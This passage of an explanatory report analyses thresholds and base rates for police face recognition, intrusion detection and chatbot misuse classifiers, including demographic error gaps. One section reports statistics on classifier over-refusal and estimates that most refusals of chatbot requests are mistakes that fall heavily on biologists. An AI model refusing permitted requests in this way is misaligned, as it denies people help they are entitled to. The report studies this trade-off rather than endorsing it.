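|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 | 81 | 810 | 8,100 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 | **28** | 262 | 2,602 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 | 37 | **127** | 1,027 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 | 136 | 181 | 631 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 | 328 | 346 | **526** |

If a miss and a false match are equally bad, a threshold of 0.85 minimizes the total harm from errors. The best threshold falls to 0.80 if a miss is ten times worse, and to 0.70 if it is a hundred times worse, even though a third of searches for people who aren't in the gallery would then return a false match.

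The threshold with the least expected harm, among the five, depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false positive, multiplied by the odds that a search is mated. The best threshold is 0.90 when this product is below about 0.04, 0.85 up to about 1.6, 0.80 up to about 21, 0.75 up to 65, and 0.70 above that.

| | 50% of searches mated | 10% mated | 1% mated |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives 10 times worse | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
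| Errors equally bad | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Misses 10 times worse | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Misses 100 times worse | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

A force that thinks a miss is a hundred times worse than a false positive should therefore use a threshold of 0.70 if half of its searches are mated, but 0.85 if only one in a hundred is.

These thresholds suit the photographs in the test, which were much better than most images from security cameras. The volunteers' eyes were about 200 pixels apart, and the laboratory required every face to be in focus. It warns that users may need to adjust the threshold for other kinds of image. The rates are also averages, and they differ greatly between demographic groups.

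### Extending the results to 19 million images

A national gallery can be much larger than the one in the test. Suppose a force used the same software to search 19 million images, which is about 106 times as many. If the software follows the formula, a non-mated search of the larger gallery is like 106 separate searches of the smaller one, and

$$\text{FPIR}_{19\text{M}} = 1-(1-\text{FPIR}_{180\text{k}})^{106}$$

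At a threshold of 0.85, the FPIR would rise from 0.2% to about 19%. At 0.80, it would rise from 2.7% to about 94%, and at 0.75 or below, nearly every non-mated search would return somebody. The TPIR would hardly change at any given threshold, because the score between two photographs of the same person does not depend on the size of the gallery.

These figures are only an illustration, because the laboratory did not test a gallery of this size and Cognitec's software may be one of those that do not follow the formula. The calculation is also too pessimistic, because it treats everyone as equally likely to have a lookalike. Suppose half the people searched for had an FPIR of 5.4% at the 0.80 threshold and the other half had zero. The average would still be 2.7%, but in the larger gallery it would rise to only about 50%, because searches for the second half would never produce a false match.

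Even so, a force should retest a threshold before carrying it over from a small test to a much larger gallery. If half the searches are mated, 2,000 searches of the larger gallery at 0.85 would produce about 190 false positives instead of 2, raising total errors from 28 to about 217. If misses and false positives count equally, a threshold of 0.90 might then be better, despite its 81 misses, but that depends on its false positive rate, which appeared only as zero in the test.

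### Why zero observed errors is not a zero rate

None of the 3,914 non-mated searches returned anyone at a threshold of 0.90, but the true FPIR could still be above zero. If the searches were independent and the true FPIR were 0.077%, or about 1 in 1,300, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no false positives. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* independent trials with no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*.

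The searches were not independent, because the laboratory used about ten photographs of each volunteer. If a volunteer has a close lookalike in the gallery, several of that volunteer's photographs are likely to match the same stranger. At a threshold of 0.80, the laboratory reports a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for the FPIR, about twice what 3,914 independent searches would produce. The test was therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent searches. At the extreme, if all of each volunteer's photographs had given the same result, it would have been only as informative as 401.

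The table shows the highest plausible FPIR at 0.90 under each assumption, and the corresponding value the formula would give for a gallery of 19 million.

| Equivalent number of independent searches | Highest plausible FPIR, 180,000 images | The same rate extended to 19 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3,914 | 0.08% | 8% |
| About 1,000 | 0.3% | 27% |
| 401 | 0.7% | 55% |

The last two rows are probably too high, since the rate at 0.90 cannot be higher than the rate at 0.85, which the laboratory measured at 0.2%. But the uncertainty is large enough to affect the choice of threshold. In the 19-million example, with both kinds of error weighted equally, 0.90 is better than 0.85 only if its FPIR is below about 14%, and the test cannot establish that. To find out, a force would need to search the full gallery for many more people known to be absent from it.

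### The chance that the person is in the gallery

Grother says that a good recent algorithm will find the right person every time if the photographs meet certain conditions and the person is in the gallery. An investigator usually cannot check whether the person is in the gallery. A custody gallery contains people the police have arrested before, so it will not include a first-time offender. The base rate for a face search is therefore the chance that the person sought is in the gallery, or equivalently, the share of searches that are mated.

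The table uses the laboratory's error rates to show how often the top candidate would be the right person.

| Share of searches mated | No threshold | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 80% | 98% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 83% |

In mated searches, where the person is in the gallery, the software ranks the right person first 99.9% of the time. A force that advertises this figure is leaving out searches for people who aren't in the gallery. With no threshold, those searches also return a top candidate, who is always the wrong person. The chance that a top candidate is the right person is therefore almost exactly the base rate, which is the share of searches where the person is in the gallery. If only one in ten of the people searched for is in the gallery, about nine out of ten top candidates are wrong.

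A force can estimate its base rate by working backwards from the alerts in its own records, as described earlier. If 12.3% of searches return a candidate at a threshold of 0.80, the estimate is (0.123 − 0.027)/(0.990 − 0.027), or 10%. This assumes that the test's error rates apply to the force's own photographs and gallery, so a force with poor images would need to measure its error rates first.

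The base rate also depends on the type of crime and on what else investigators know. If other evidence suggests that the thief is local and has a criminal record, a search of local custody photographs is much more likely to be mated than a search for an unknown face in a crowd.

Adding people to the gallery raises both the base rate and the FPIR. Suppose expanding a gallery from 180,000 to 19 million images raised the share of mated searches from 10% to 50%. At a threshold of 0.85, 1,000 searches of the small gallery would find 97 people and wrongly name about 2. If the formula holds, 1,000 searches of the large gallery would find 487 people and wrongly name about 95. At that threshold, the expansion is worthwhile only if a false identification is less than about four times as bad as a miss. If the base rate rose only to 12%, the larger gallery would find about 20 more people and wrongly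 name about 166 more.

Police sometimes try to confirm a match by showing the candidate's photograph to a witness, but a larger gallery also makes this check less reliable. Argueta and colleagues showed participants photographs of a man and later asked them to pick him out of a lineup of six. In some lineups, the researchers replaced him with the most similar stranger from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. The other five faces stayed the same. When the stranger came from a larger gallery, participants were more likely to identify the wrong person and more confident in their choice. The experiment used only eight target faces, all of Black men, so the size of the effect may differ with other faces.

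The software selected the stranger because he resembled the target, so a witness who notices the same resemblance adds little new evidence. Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police who used face recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a lineup unless they have other evidence against that person.

### Detecting that the person is absent

Researchers have looked for better ways than a low score to tell that the person sought is not in the gallery. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that many galleries hold several photographs of each person. If the top candidate is the right person, their other photographs should also rank near the top, whereas those of a stranger who matched because of a similar beard, expression or lighting should rank much lower.

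The method feeds the ranks of three other photographs of the top candidate to a small neural network, which predicts whether the search is mated. To train the network, Bhatta and colleagues ran every search twice, once with the subject's photographs in the gallery and once without. They then tested the network on new searches, half of them mated. The table shows the share of correct predictions for African American men in a large collection of mugshots.

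| Probe | Score threshold | Ranks of other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original mugshot | 71.4% | 97.7% |
| Blurred | 72.5% | 97.4% |
| Low resolution | 71.6% | 93.3% |

The comparison is less favourable to the new method than it looks. Bhatta and colleagues set the score threshold to allow only one false positive in 10,000 searches, then judged it by its overall accuracy. If the threshold met that target, its 71.4% accuracy means it missed about 57% of mated searches and produced almost no false positives. A more lenient threshold would have been much more accurate. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, used photographs from the same collection and found that a threshold tuned to balance the two kinds of error was right 99.6% to 99.9% of the time on good images.

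The stronger argument for the new approach is that a threshold tuned on good images fails on poor ones. Pangelinan and colleagues set a threshold of 0.495 using good photographs, then reduced the probes to 14 by 14 pixels. True-match scores fell so far that the same threshold accepted fewer than 2% of mated searches. The best threshold for these tiny images was between 0.30 and 0.33. Gallery size had a much smaller effect in this experiment. Increasing it from 2,500 to 12,500 people raised the best threshold for the tiny images from 0.296 to 0.322.

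A user could set a different threshold for each level of image quality, but would have to measure each probe's quality and know the right threshold for that quality. The rank-based method does not fully avoid this problem, because Bhatta and colleagues trained a separate network for each type of image and each demographic group. The method also does not work for a candidate with only one photograph in the gallery.

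Pangelinan and colleagues tested a method that needs no tuning. They ran each search with ten versions of the same algorithm, which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. If all ten ranked the same person first, the method treated the search as mated. The versions tend to rank the right person first when that person is in the gallery, but are likely to rank different lookalikes first otherwise.

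The next table compares this vote with a threshold tuned separately for each type of image, in a gallery of 12,500 people with two photographs each.

| Probe and method | Mated searches accepted | Non-mated searches wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Good image, tuned threshold | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Good image, vote of ten | 100% | 6.1% |
| 14 by 14 pixels, tuned threshold | 64.1% | 34.6% |
| 14 by 14 pixels, vote of ten | 33.2% | 1.6% |

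For good images, the threshold is clearly better. For very poor ones, the two methods have almost the same overall accuracy, about 65%, but the vote produces far fewer false positives. The vote is about 21 times as likely to accept a mated search as a non-mated one, while the threshold is about twice as likely. If one search in ten is mated, about 70% of the searches accepted by the vote are mated, compared with 17% for the threshold. A user who cares more about misses would still prefer the threshold, because the vote rejects two-thirds of the people who are in the gallery.

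Neither method has been shown to work at the scale of a national database. The largest gallery Pangelinan and colleagues used held about 13,000 people, all Black men, and they made the poor images by degrading good ones. They warn that in a gallery of millions, one stranger may resemble the probe so closely that all ten versions match that stranger.

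## Screening crowds and message streams for rare targets

Police who search a photo database for a thief's face already know that there is a thief, but a camera on a shopping street checks everyone who walks past, and hardly any of them are wanted. Software that reads every message to a chatbot, or every entry in a network's logs, also looks for rare targets. Almost every case could trigger a false alert, so even a small false positive rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones.

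### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to software that looks for signs of break-ins on a computer network. The imagined network has a couple of dozen users and writes a million log records a day. Two people a day try to break in, and each attempt leaves traces in about ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 records in a million, or 1 in 50,000.

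Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each. The table shows the share of alarms that are correct if the software catches 70% of intrusions and if it catches all of them.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Alarms correct, 70% caught | Alarms correct, 100% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1.4% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 12% | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% | 67% |
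| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 93% | 95% |

Raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% multiplies the odds that an alarm is correct by only 1.4, and the rate can go no higher. The false positive rate can fall by a factor of ten, or a thousand, which raises those odds by the same factor. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor in such a system is its ability to suppress false alarms, not its ability to recognise intrusions.

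When real cases are rare, most alerts are correct only if the false positive rate is below the base rate multiplied by the true positive rate. In Axelsson's example, where the detector catches 70% of real cases, that limit is 14 in a million.

Axelsson thought staff would stop responding to alarms if half of them were false, though the evidence came from power stations and paper mills because nobody had studied the question in computer security. Several detectors of the time had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close to the target in tests, but those results might not carry over to real networks. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would write more log records without attracting proportionately more intruders.

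### A million faces

Suppose a million people walk past a camera, 100 of them are on a watchlist, and the software catches 80 of those 100.

| False positive rate | False alerts | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 44% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 89% |
| 3 in a million | 3 | 96% |

Alerts can still be useful at a low base rate if the false positive rate is low enough. Achieving that without missing most real cases depends on how well the software separates them from everything else. If the scores for the two groups follow bell curves with equal spreads, catching 80% of real cases with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 requires the curves to be 3.9 standard deviations apart, and a rate of 3 in a million requires 5.4. The system in the earlier examples, with curves 2 standard deviations apart, would catch fewer than 1% of real cases at a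 false positive rate of 3 in a million.

### What London's deployments found

In live facial recognition, cameras film passers-by and software compares each face with a watchlist, mostly of people wanted by the police or the courts. If a similarity score reaches the threshold, the software alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person. The software checks each face against the whole watchlist, so the false positive rate per face grows with the watchlist's size, as it does with a gallery's.

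According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, live facial recognition gave London's Metropolitan Police 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct. The alerts led to 962 arrests. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) puts the number of faces scanned at more than three million, so there were about three false alerts per million faces. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, later gave a figure of 12 false alerts for a full year, again from more than three million faces.

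The figures for 2026 are more useful because they come with the threshold. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment from 6 January to 16 October, all at a threshold of 0.64 and nearly all with watchlists of 16,800 to 18,800 people. The rows add up to about 2,880 alerts from roughly 4.65 million faces, with 17 alerts confirmed as false. POST gives the threshold for the 2024–25 alerts as 0.6. The difference may matter, because Biometric Update reported that when the National Physical Laboratory tested the software in 2022 with a watchlist of 178,000, it found eight false positives at thresholds of 0.60 to 0.62 and none at 0.64 or above.

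For comparison, Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against facial recognition, reports figures from a Metropolitan Police deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020. Its *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports figures from a trial that the British Transport Police ran at London railway stations.

| Deployment | Faces | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Share of alerts that were false |
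|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 1 | 7 | 814 | 88% |
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 2,067 | 10 | about 3 | 0.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, 2026 to 16 October | about 4.65 million | about 2,860 | 17 | about 4 | 0.6% |
| Railway stations, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | about 3 | 100% |

The station trial had about the same false positive rate per face as the Metropolitan Police, yet its only alert was wrong. If people on the watchlist had triggered alerts as often as on London's streets in 2026, the trial would have produced about 200 correct alerts. Either hardly anyone on the watchlist used those stations or the system missed those who did, and the counts can't show which. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by the end of the trial the police had spent £320,000 and scanned more than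 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

Compared with Oxford Circus in 2020, the 2026 deployments had about 220 times fewer false alerts per face and about five times as many correct ones. South East Londoner, a local news site, reports that the false share of alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure is exactly seven in eight, so it appears to be based on the eight alerts at Oxford Circus. The recent rates are much more reliable because they come from thousands of alerts.

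These figures, however, depend on the force's own judgement of which alerts were correct. The 2026 record marks about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of them were false, the false share would be 2.3% instead of 0.6%, and the false-alert rate would be about 14 per million faces.

Base rates also vary within London. On 17 July 2026, cameras on Brixton Road scanned about 28,600 faces and produced 25 alerts, all correct. On 6 August, cameras near Leicester Square scanned about 28,200 faces at the same threshold and produced one alert, also correct. At the year's average false positive rate, each crowd would produce about 0.1 false alerts. If those days were typical, over 99% of alerts would be correct in Brixton, but only about 91% near Leicester Square.

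### Errors per face, errors per alert and misses

The ten false alerts of 2024–25 were 0.0003% of faces scanned and 0.5% of alerts. The second figure is more than a thousand times the first because the cameras scanned more than a thousand faces for every alert. Big Brother Watch objects that the rate per face makes the technology look much more accurate than it is. That objection is fair for Oxford Circus, where the software wrongly flagged only 0.08% of the people who passed, but seven of its eight alerts were false.

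Someone deciding whether to walk past the camera needs the rate per face, which gives an innocent passer-by's risk of a false alert. An officer deciding how firmly to treat someone the software has flagged needs the share of alerts that are correct. Even when that share is 99%, one alert in a hundred is wrong. South East Londoner describes a man whom officers held for 30 minutes, demanding fingerprints and threatening arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents.

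Neither figure includes people on the watchlist who walk past without triggering an alert. The Metropolitan Police's software produced 2,067 correct alerts in 2024–25. If it caught 90% of the wanted people who passed the cameras, it missed about 230, and if it caught half, it missed about 2,070. The published alert figures would be the same in both cases.

Axelsson points out that when real cases are very rare, nearly every case without an alarm is harmless, however bad the detector is, so being right about those cases is little evidence that the detector works.

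To measure misses, a police force has to know who on the watchlist passed the cameras, so it adds volunteers' photographs to the list and sends the volunteers past. In a field trial of the system used by Essex Police, the software identified just over half of the volunteers, according to Biometric Update.

A police force could eliminate almost all its false alerts by raising the threshold until the software caught hardly anyone. A low false alert figure therefore can't show that the software works well without a true positive rate measured at the same threshold.

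### Is one false alert per 1,000 faces a strict limit?

The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, advises a false alert rate of 0.1% or less in most scenarios, or at most one false alert for every 1,000 people who pass. It bases this on operational experience. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* calls the figure a "national requirement".

This limit is loose for the crowds that police scan. It would have allowed about 4,650 false alerts in the 2026 deployments, where the Metropolitan Police recorded 17. If there had been that many false alerts and the number of correct alerts had not changed, only 38% of all alerts would have been correct. The Oxford Circus deployment and the station trial both met the limit.

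How strict the limit is depends on the base rate. The results below assume that the software catches 80% of the people on the watchlist and produces exactly one false alert per 1,000 faces.

| People on the watchlist among passers-by | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 800 | 50% |
| 1 in 90 | 90% |

In 2026, the Metropolitan Police had about one correct alert per 1,600 faces. Unless the software missed most of the wanted people, they were many times too rare for the limit to guarantee that 90% of alerts were correct.

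The limit is also a rate, so the number of false alerts it allows grows with the crowd. A station with 50,000 passers-by a day could have 50 false alerts a day and still comply. The College recognises that the number of people scanned greatly affects the number of false alerts, and a force has to be able to handle them. For someone who walks past a camera 500 times a year, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a 39% chance of at least one false alert, compared with about 0.2% at the Metropolitan Police's 2026 rate. These figures assume that each pass is independent, but most people would never trigger an alert, while someone who closely resembled a person on the list might trigger one repeatedly.

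One advantage of a loose limit is that a force can check it with a small test. By the rule of thumb for zero observed errors, if 3,000 independent faces produce no false alerts, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Confirming a rate of 3 in a million would take a million faces. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* reports that cameras at the port of Holyhead, also using a threshold of 0.64, scanned about 7,500 faces that month and produced two alerts, both correct. This suggests that the system meets the limit, but its false positive rate could still be a hundred times London's.

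A force that wants most of its alerts to be correct could set its limit on the false positive rate from its own base rate. If one passer-by in 10,000 is on the watchlist and the software catches 80% of people on it, keeping 90% of alerts correct requires a false positive rate below about 1 in 110,000. London's systems already have a much lower rate. But a force must first estimate the base rate, and the estimate will be uncertain at a new location.

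### Misuse classifiers on chatbot traffic

Chatbot developers use classifiers to screen conversations for dangerous requests, such as for help making biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that adding such classifiers raised the share of real user traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for Anthropic's improved system.

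Nearly all users are harmless, so nearly all of these refusals are probably mistakes. The table applies the rates to a million requests, assuming the classifiers catch 90% of real misuse. The base rates are guesses, because nobody outside the company can count misuse attempts, and the company can count only the ones it finds.

| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals per million requests | 3,800 | 500 |
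| Share correct if 1 request in 100,000 is misuse | 0.2% | 2% |
| Share correct if 1 request in 10,000 is misuse | 2% | 18% |

Even the 2026 rate is more than 100 times the Metropolitan Police's rate of false alerts per face. That can be reasonable, since a wrong refusal denies someone an answer, while a false alert on the street can get an innocent person handcuffed. If one request in 100,000 is misuse, the 2026 system wrongly refuses about 55 requests for each real attempt it stops. Using it is better than having no classifier if missing a real attempt is more than 55 times as bad as a wrong refusal, which is surely true when the attempt is to get help with a biological weapon. The system's threshold may still be too strict or too lenient, depending on the requests that score close to it.

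The same scores would need a higher threshold if the company used them to close accounts. At that base rate, closing an account after every refusal would penalize users for about 490 harmless requests per million in order to catch nine harmful ones. A company can use one threshold for refusing a request and a much higher one for suspending a user.

The 2026 system reaches its low refusal rate in two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to one that uses more. Suppose 100 requests in a million are misuse, and the first stage passes on 95 of them along with 5% of the harmless requests, about 50,000. The base rate at the second stage is then 0.19%, 19 times as high as before. If the second stage wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless requests it receives, the company refuses 500 harmless requests, or 0.05% of the traffic. The first threshold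 should be low enough to flag even mildly suspicious requests, because the second stage can't catch misuse that the first one misses. The second stage also has to use better or different evidence, because a copy of the first classifier would flag the same 50,000 requests again.

Wrongly refusing only 0.05% of all requests can still be a serious nuisance for some users. Suppose one request in 100 is about biology, and all 500 wrong refusals in a million requests fall on those 10,000. Biologists would then have 5% of their questions wrongly refused, while everyone else would have none.

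## One threshold, different error rates between groups

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups, as with the biologists who receive all of a misuse classifier's wrong refusals. Similarly, if face recognition software tends to give higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another, a larger share of the first group's pairs will reach any given threshold and be wrongly matched.

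Suppose the scores of non-cases follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but the mean is 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

| Threshold | Group A wrongly flagged | Group B wrongly flagged | Ratio | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 1.9 | 15.0 |
| −2 | 97.7% | 99.4% | 1.02 | 1.7 |

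As the threshold falls, the ratio shrinks steadily, while the gap grows and then closes because the system eventually flags nearly everyone. The software is the same in every row, so a claim that one group gets "five times as many false positives" means little without the threshold.

### Group results for the UK police algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory broke down its results for the Police National Database software by volunteers' self-reported sex and ethnicity. Its gallery held about 30,000 images from each of the six groups below. The table gives the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at four thresholds.

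| Group | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

Age mattered too. At 0.80, the rate was 5.2% for volunteers in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

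When the threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.70, the ratio of Black women's false positive rate to white women's falls from about 99 to 5, while the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 57. The ratio of 99 is very imprecise because white women's rate of 0.1% represents roughly one false positive, from 82 women with about ten photographs each. But chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, since white volunteers had significantly fewer false positives than Black and Asian volunteers.

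The gap between the two groups' false positive rates is a better measure of harm than the ratio. In 1,000 non-mated searches for each group, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 adds 617 false positives for Black women and 148 for white women. A police force that judged fairness by the ratio alone would count this as a great improvement, although it leaves both groups worse off.

The ratio matters more to an investigator deciding how far to trust a match. If one search in ten is for someone who is in the database, a candidate returned at the 0.80 threshold is the right person about 99% of the time in searches for white women, but only 53% of the time in searches for Black women. An investigator who relied on the average, about 80%, would trust matches for Black women too much. If a police force publishes each group's error rates, people can calculate whichever figure they need.

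### A strict threshold moves the difference to misses

At a threshold of 0.90, no group had any false positives. But the true positive identification rate (TPIR) was 97.9% for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers, and all three differences were statistically significant. The software missed 1% of mated searches for Asian men and 17% for Black men. At 0.80, it missed between 0.4% and 1.4% of mated searches in every group.

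Asian volunteers' scores were higher than white volunteers' both for true matches and for strangers, so a higher threshold for Asian volunteers nearly removes the difference in error rates. At a threshold of 0.85, Asian volunteers would have a TPIR of 99.2% and an FPIR of 0.2%. At 0.80, white volunteers would have a TPIR of 98.7% and an FPIR of 0.04%. Changing the threshold cannot fix the difference for Black volunteers, because the software separates true matches from strangers less well for them. Strangers scored higher in their searches, but their true matches were less likely to pass the strictest threshold.

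### The mix of searches and the mix of the gallery

When police search a gallery of photographs for an unknown suspect, a false match harms the person whose photograph the software wrongly returns, rather than the person in the probe image. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, so the demographic mix of the probes affects who is wrongly returned. The laboratory calculated the demographic make-up of the top candidates at a threshold of 0.70 in searches where the person in the probe had no photograph in the gallery. It did this once with equal numbers of probes from each group and once with probes in proportion to arrests in England and Wales.

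| Group | Equal mix: probes | Equal mix: candidates | Arrest mix: probes | Arrest mix: candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 17% | 37% | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 17% | 12% | 9% | 16% |
| Asian women | 17% | 20% | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 17% | 19% | 7% | 27% |
| White women | 17% | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 17% | 4% | 69% | 29% |

The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does. With the arrest mix, Black women's share of wrong candidates falls from 37% to 9%. But the algorithm is still biased, as Black women are only 1% of the people searched for in that mix. White men are 69% of the people searched for and 29% of the wrong candidates. If police search for one group more often than its offending warrants, its members will also get more false matches, even from an unbiased algorithm.

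The gallery's makeup also affects error rates, because the more images it holds from one group, the more likely a search for someone in that group is to return a lookalike. Suppose a gallery of the same size followed the arrest mix, and every false match came from the same group as the probe. By the formula for gallery size, the FPIR at a threshold of 0.70 would fall from 72% to about 7% for Black women and rise from 8% to about 31% for white men. This is a rough estimate, but it shows that a force cannot assume group rates from a balanced gallery apply to its own.

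### What NIST found

NIST ran much larger tests for *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2019). One used a gallery of 800,000 Black men and 800,000 white men, all aged 21 to 40, and others compared women and men of the same race. NIST set each algorithm's threshold to give white men a chosen false positive identification rate (FPIR), such as 0.3%, and then measured the other groups' error rates at that threshold.

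The main report of the same study also compared photographs from people applying for immigration benefits. False match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, often with a hundredfold difference between countries. Some algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training photographs matter. Women had higher rates than men, but this difference was smaller than the difference between races. Children and elderly people had higher rates than middle-aged adults. The UK test found the lowest rate in its oldest group, but that group began at 42 and so included many middle-aged people.

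Not every algorithm follows this pattern. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) gives NIST's 2022 figures for an algorithm from Corsight, the company whose software Essex Police uses. At a threshold that gave white men a false match rate of 10 in 10,000, the rate was 7 for Black men, 5 for white women and 11 for Black women. Jennings, an Essex Police superintendent, says the difference between the highest and lowest rates, 6 in 10,000, was the smallest of any algorithm tested at the time.

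That difference is reassuring only at the threshold NIST used, which is far too lenient for a street camera. With 2,000 people on a watchlist, even a false match rate of 5 in 10,000 would trigger a false alert for about 63% of passers-by. The force uses a much stricter threshold, at which the groups' rates could differ by a larger factor.

### Two tests of the Essex system

In the Essex field trial in February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past police cameras in Chelmsford, using the force's threshold of 55. The software identified just over half of the participants on the watchlist. According to Jennings, its identification rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black participants than for white participants. The difference was statistically significant, and the force temporarily suspended its deployments.

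The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found no significant difference between ethnic groups in identification rates at the same threshold. The laboratory ran the software on video of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff in 2022. The software identified 90.8% of Black volunteers, 90.7% of Asian volunteers and 87.6% of white volunteers.

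The two results are compatible, because a difference that is not significant could plausibly be due to chance but may still be real. In the laboratory test, the gap between Black and white volunteers was 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2, so the true gap could easily be zero or 7 points. At a threshold of 40, the gap was again 3.2 points, but the variation between ethnic groups was significant because results varied less from person to person.

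The same difference in scores also produces a wider gap between groups when the system misses half the people it should find than when it misses few. Suppose true-match scores follow a bell curve in each group, and the average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher for Black people. If the system finds 50% of the white people it should, it finds 60% of the Black people. If it finds 89% of the white people, it finds 93% of the Black people. The same difference in scores could therefore produce a gap of 10 percentage points in Chelmsford and 4 in the laboratory.

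Conditions also differed between sessions. In the laboratory's videos, the share of volunteers identified ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. That Piccadilly session had more Black volunteers than any other session, which may explain some of their higher identification rate.

The laboratory tested all six combinations of sex and ethnicity together and found no significant variation. This is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it sounds, because the system identified 94.3% of Black men and 86.5% of white men, a gap of about three standard errors. Although comparing the highest and lowest of six groups exaggerates the contrast, both tests found that Black men were the easiest to identify.

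Both tests provide little evidence on false alerts. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people misidentified in Chelmsford were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. If race made no difference, there would be about a 4% chance that four or more of the six were Black. In the laboratory, only three people triggered false alerts at a threshold of 55, too few to compare groups. At 50, ten people did, and the differences between groups were significant. With a watchlist of 180,000, the rate was 2.7% for Black women and zero for white volunteers. The difference probably persists at 55, where false alerts are too rare for a test of this size to detect it.

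### Raising the threshold for everyone

A stricter threshold for everyone is easy to introduce and needs no information about anyone's race or sex. It also reduces the number of people wrongly flagged in every group, especially where the rate was highest. But it increases misses, and in the test of the police database software, misses were more common in some groups than in others. More misses in one group may matter to the suspects' victims even if the police accept them, and could make it harder for police to find missing people from that group.

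A force also can't be sure that a strict threshold has made the groups' error rates equal. The error rate of zero for Black women at a threshold of 0.90 comes from about 60 volunteers. If each volunteer's photographs all gave the same result, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%.

### Separate thresholds

A user could instead choose a separate threshold for each group. The table uses the laboratory's results to compare the policies, with 1,000 mated and 1,000 non-mated searches for each of two groups.

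| Threshold | Black women: misses | Black women: false positives | White women: misses | White women: false positives | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for both | 6 | 99 | 14 | 1 | 120 |
| 0.85 for both | 20 | 12 | 32 | 0 | 64 |
| 0.90 for both | 99 | 0 | 79 | 0 | 178 |
| 0.85 for Black women, 0.80 for white women | 20 | 12 | 14 | 1 | 47 |

If a miss and a false positive are equally bad, separate thresholds do best, because a score of 0.80 is weaker evidence of a match for a Black woman than for a white woman. But if a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive, 0.80 does about as well as any of these thresholds for both groups. Minimizing total harm would then leave Black women with a false positive rate of 9.9%.

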